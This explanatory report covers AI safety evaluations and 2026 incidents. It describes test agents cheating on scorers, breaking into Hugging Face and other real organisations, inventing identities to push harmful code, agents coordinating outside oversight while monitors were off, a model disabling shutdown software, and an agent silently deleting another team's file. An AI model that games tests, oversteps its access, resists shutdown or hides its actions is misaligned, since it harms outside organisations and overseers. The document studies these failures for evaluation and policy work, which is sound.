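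The curve requires each attempt to be scored as a success or a failure, and cheating is hard to score as either. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold.

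| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The attempts with cheating were otherwise like the rest |
| Success | Over 270 hours | | The model could have solved the task honestly |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% (four out of six) if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The first figure suggests a horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest a horizon above it.

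If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it will cheat most on the hardest tasks, so excluding those attempts discards the results that would show where its ability ends. METR was left with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining data constrained the curve so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Estimates of 71 and 270 hours also lie far beyond the longest tasks in the set, so they depend on how the curve continues where there are no results.

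The usual rule can also underestimate a model's ability. Transformer notes that it puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. But a model that could have solved many of the tasks honestly would get the same low score, and underestimating a dangerous capability is more serious than overestimating it. METR adds that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a change of wording could change the measured horizon without any change in ability.

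METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so its own test contributed little to the conclusion.

The cheating was itself useful evidence. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had detected and reported it, and gave OpenAI credit for extensively monitoring its models in internal use. Less than two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model cheated on another test, and this time broke into another company's systems.

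### When tests reached real systems

In three sets of cases from 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations. The tests were meant to measure capability, but they also gave evidence about propensity and control.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software to obtain a hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

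*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

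The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the hidden text, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this effort did not raise their scores. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

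OpenAI missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. The monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related system failure in early July did not realise how significant this behaviour was. Their repair incidentally erased the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as describing warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

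Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin, which the company's own monitoring had detected. OpenAI's security staff did not receive an alert about suspicious activity until July 19, and they traced the Hugging Face intrusion to their own agents a day later.

METR's reassurance from June was therefore only partly right. The agents reasoned openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI's monitors flagged much of it when the company later ran them on the records. But although OpenAI was monitoring agents elsewhere in the company, nobody had switched the monitors on where these agents were running, so they gave no protection at the time.

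#### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in the test environment of an outside company, Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

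The first of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic and Irregular missed the problem for about three months. They could have found it by checking the connections beforehand, watching the runs live or reading more of the transcripts. None of the three affected organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected as much but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model had already broken into its target when it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

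Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but notes that these cases weren't a controlled comparison. Its caution is justified, because each model faced a different exercise and Mythos 5 behaved much worse in a test in Britain.

#### The UK institute's open-internet runs

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out how much the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into public software and invented identities to persuade the person responsible for the software, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

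The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Some runs also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, since they behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

AISI itself discovered the problem on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test, which could have blocked the behaviour earlier.

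### Had any test predicted this?

Capability tests had given fair warning that the agents could do such things, since developers and AISI already had results showing models breaking into simulated networks. METR's June evaluation also pointed to the motive in the Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already searched for hidden answers and information about how its work would be checked. This is easier to see in hindsight, because every model that AISI examined for cheating attempted it, and most cheating leads to a wrong score rather than a break-in.

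Nobody seems to have measured how often an agent under test would attack outsiders. AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of this behaviour. The incidents therefore contradict assumptions about safe testing more than they contradict any published score. Two of these assumptions were that an exercise with fictional targets poses little risk and that an agent told it has no internet access will have none.

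After these incidents, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. AISI published its simulation of unrequested supply-chain attacks two months after its own incident. A test designed after an incident will fit that incident, so its predictive validity depends on whether its results for new models match what those models later do.

OpenAI's new evaluation found that a model's tendency to compromise systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. If that is right, the failure rate from a test of the bare model could overstate the danger of the public product a hundredfold. However, OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, and it used ExploitGym tasks rather than the work that customers bring. The reduction is also hard to interpret until the starting rate is known.

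### Why the incidents give no rate

An incident settles the question of whether something can happen. After July 2026, no developer could reasonably claim that agents never attack outsiders unless somebody tells them to. How often they do so is a separate question, and the answer needs a second number:

rate = number of cases / number of comparable uses

Anthropic and AISI are unusual in having published both:

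| Runs | With unsanctioned access or actions | Total examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI's test, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |

The overall share in AISI's test is almost 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's review. AISI's agents had open internet access by design, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access, many of which may have offered no real opportunity or no reason to take it. A fairer comparison would include only runs with a live connection and a task that the agent could not easily solve. Anthropic's search could also have missed cases, since a fourth incident was found later.

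Even within one test, the runs are not independent. One agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. So the 21% for Mythos 5 partly reflects one agent's influence on others. The effect was far stronger at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active in the shared messages at the height of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Because these agents were following the same plan, their actions are closer to one failure than to hundreds of independent ones.

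This also makes it hard to decide whether to measure risk for each agent or for the whole group. If agents fail independently, doubling their number roughly doubles the expected number of failures. If one agent's failure can spread to others, a test of single agents will underestimate the danger of running thousands at once, however many times the tester repeats it. ExploitGym gave OpenAI a score for each agent, but the most important event involved all the agents together.

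Lists of incidents from several companies don't include the number of tasks the agents performed, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. METR has documented 44 cases in which a leading company's agent defied its user's wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate would be about one in 230,000 if those cases came from ten million comparable tasks, but one in 230 million if they came from ten billion. The count can also rise because companies look harder, and a company that never searches its transcripts will report none. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

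Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic states that the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its cases, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Neither statement establishes that ordinary use is safe, because companies read only some of the transcripts from ordinary use, where agents may also have access to valuable systems.

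METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Incident records would be more useful for prediction if companies also recorded how many tasks gave an agent a similar opportunity to misbehave and how reliably their monitors would have caught a failure. With those two numbers for several models, researchers could check whether the models that behave worst in AISI's simulations also behave worst in real use.

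## What developers and independent testers publish

Researchers can compare test scores with later behaviour only if someone publishes the scores, and nobody seems to have done so for most models from China's largest AI companies. In October 2026, Reuters reported that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, had reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The firm found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine releases (1.1%) had results by launch.

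### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis searched model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests), release notes and technical reports. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained its model to be safe, or had evaluated it, did not count. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions.

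That last rule is defensible, because a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the main model, but it greatly affects the percentage. A company that releases one large model with nine smaller versions and publishes results only for the large one has a disclosure rate of 10%, while a company that publishes the same tests for its only model has a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by these percentages, since companies name and count their versions differently.

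The rate also depends on which models are counted. Röttger and colleagues checked leading models and found a reported safety evaluation for just over half of them, while SemiAnalysis included every model it could find, 116 of them research models. But the research models can't explain SemiAnalysis's low rate. Even if all 31 disclosures concerned the other 741 models, which the companies built for products, the rate would be only 4.2%.

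SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count can't show that Chinese developers publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release smaller versions. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more telling because it doesn't depend on how many small versions a company releases.

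#### Unpublished tests

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases, but acknowledged that the companies may have tested them privately. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Arab48 points out that describing such a policy is different from publishing a result that readers can match to a model.

Some Chinese testing also happens outside developers' own release process. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invited companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A search of developers' documents could miss results that only CAICT published.

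Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish more. According to SemiAnalysis, the country's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The government warns in its latest safety framework that models may deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but the framework imposes no requirements based on a model's capabilities.

### Developers and outsiders measure different things

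Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers publish about their models with what other people publish later. They covered seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

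They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The release reports included technical papers, system cards, blog posts and press releases. For outside research, they searched for papers on each topic and kept the peer-reviewed ones. They also included public leaderboards and interviewed developers about why they reported things or left them out.

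Developers' reporting on these topics was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Some of the difference in rigour probably comes from how the sources were selected, since peer review was required for outside evaluators' papers but not for developers' press releases.

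The study also left out joint evaluations by developers and organisations such as AISI and METR, because these mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore publish a long and careful report on cyber attacks and still appear in the study to disclose little. Some of the study's many co-authors had worked on the models or evaluations it covers. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to all the material.

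More outside testing would help fill the gaps in evidence about bias but would do almost nothing to fill those about labour conditions. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it gives worse answers in one dialect than in another, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the computing cost, or how much the company paid its content moderators. Reuel and colleagues found that developers gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

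### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies rather than individual models. It covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in the development of advanced AI. It uses an independent panel of reviewers, surveys the companies and collects published evidence.

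The survey asks about practices that a company may not have made public, such as how it tests models that only its own staff use. This partly addresses the objection that a disclosure audit punishes companies for work they haven't published. But the companies supply the answers, and outsiders can check few of them. The survey also covers topics unevenly, with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and six on outside safety tests before release.

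The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. Its evidence ends on November 8, 2025, a month before publication, so it does not cover the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

An index is useful to an investor or legislator who wants to know how a company manages risk. It is a poor guide to a particular model, because a company could earn a better governance grade by improving its whistleblowing policy without publishing any new test results.

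### What a result must come with

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful help in 2% of tests. Readers could easily misjudge that figure if the report omits the model version, the elicitation effort, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs or the uncertainty. In a fuller report, the developer would state that testers sent 500 different requests, once each, to the version released on October 17, with all safeguards on and using jailbreaks that two experts had spent a week developing. The developer would add that the model gave harmful help in 10 of the 500 replies, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%.

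Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, supplied much of this information when it tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations and named the exact version, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface between October 4 and 25, and said it had received no money, free computing or special access from the company. It also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

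DeepSeek released this version on October 17, nearly two weeks after testing began, so the earliest runs presumably used older versions for comparison. Fangcun found that the new version did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests. Combining the results under the name "DeepSeek V4" would hide that improvement.

The instructions can matter even more. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. A developer could accurately quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one, and readers could not reconcile them without knowing the instructions.

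Elicitation is harder to describe, because a tester may not realise that a set-up is unsuitable. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, particularly in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic still found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. A result against the tester's commercial interest deserves some extra trust, although an unsuitable set-up can distort scores in either direction.

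### Before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report two kinds of results for dangerous abilities. A *pre-mitigation* evaluation tests what the model can do before the developer adds safety measures. A *post-mitigation* evaluation tests whether those measures work, including against people who try to get around them.

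They illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. These questions were mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

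| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A report on knowledge alone would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, even though GPT-4o complied far more often. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied at similar rates, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so a report on compliance alone would miss that a criminal could do more harm with o1 after finding a good jailbreak or stealing its weights. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled interface as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure.

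The case study is only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds between high and low arbitrarily (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance). A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer, and written chemistry questions don't test the kind of practical work that most participants in the biology trial failed at.

The distinction still matters for current models, as the hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's protections in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests suggests. The pre-mitigation result matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

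Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may not want to publish everything, but want them to disclose at least whether a model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. Publishing the raw scores would be better, since readers could see how close the model came to the threshold. They also want government institutes to have secure access to models before mitigation, so that outsiders can check the company's claim.

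### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Few models have results for every benchmark. For example, the report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, and the one on Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. The benchmark covers 20 models. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file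 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

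The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean much less. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. More repeats of the same scenarios would therefore provide little evidence of how it behaves in other scenarios.

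The scores also vary widely within a single company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge one of them by its developer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports in its headline that open models fared worst, but closed models have the two highest cheating rates.

#### One attempt or fifteen

Open models did do worst on another of the benchmarks, which tests resistance to prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in material an agent reads. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

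Gray Swan reports its tests of chemical and biological safeguards differently, as the chance that they fail on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards failed 1.4% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with Gemini's 2.3% for prompt injection, because if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would be about 19%. The two benchmarks also test different things, so these results don't show which model is safer. A failure rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it covers.

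The unit of counting also affected the results of a red-teaming competition that Gray Swan ran in November. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A company that wants to know what share of its answers are harmful needs the first percentage, while the second is closer to the chance that a motivated person will eventually break a safeguard.

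All these safeguard tests are post-mitigation evaluations. They measure how often attackers get past a model's protections, but not how useful its answers would be to someone building a weapon.

### Who pays the independent testers

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Faisal reports that it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. According to iAfrica, the company also says it controls its findings. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt-injection result. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates.

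Gray Swan's ties to developers don't show that its results are biased, and Nvidia's poor score suggests that the company will publish bad news about a partner. But the ties make it more important that others can check the work. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment free of charge but keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was right to label a particular action as cheating. An auditor with no ties to any developer could inspect a sample of the runs in confidence.

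Other comparisons raise similar questions. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that published the work by Bowen and colleagues, announced its own ranking of safeguards in July 2026. In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it claims a hundredfold gap between leading models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a safety index that tests both harmful and legitimate requests. Its risk categories come from Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia makes some of the models that such an index compares, and it could influence a ranking by helping to define the risks, even if it has no role in the scoring.

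The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for calling a test independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these conditions leave large loopholes. They don't cover an evaluator's recent employment or pending job offers at the company under test. They require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly forbid control by one. An evaluator's donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

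Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in a rulebook can't support a claim that strong, because an incentive to be lenient isn't evidence that a particular evaluator was lenient. The hardest of these problems to solve is future access. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, and declaring current funding wouldn't reveal that reason.

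Fangcun avoided that pressure by using the same public interface as any customer, but this meant it could test only the product that DeepSeek chose to offer. Testing a closed model before safety mitigations are added, or inspecting its internal states, requires the developer's cooperation. A legal right of access for qualified testers would weaken this trade-off, because the developer could no longer refuse them future access.

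### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have some good reasons for keeping parts of their tests private. Gray Swan withholds its test items because published questions could end up in training data. A detailed account of a successful attack could also help criminals. A company may also distrust its own results, as Anthropic did with some of its figures for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Developers also withhold some information mainly to protect themselves. Reuel and colleagues suggest that some standard forms for documenting AI systems never became common because developers feared revealing potentially unlawful uses of training data. Their interviews also suggest that many gaps exist simply because nobody inside the company had made disclosure a priority.

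The danger of leaks justifies withholding test questions and attack methods, but not the model version, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs or the margin of error, which wouldn't help a criminal or a model in training. A company that distrusts a result can publish it with a warning and let readers judge it for themselves.

Reuel and colleagues recommend laws that require developers to disclose information only they have, together with shared infrastructure for collecting outside evaluations. Their interviews support the case for legal duties, since developers said compliance was one of the few things that made disclosure a higher priority. But a badly written law could produce little useful information. If it asked only whether a company had evaluated its model, the company could comply with a single sentence, which SemiAnalysis would rightly have counted as no result.
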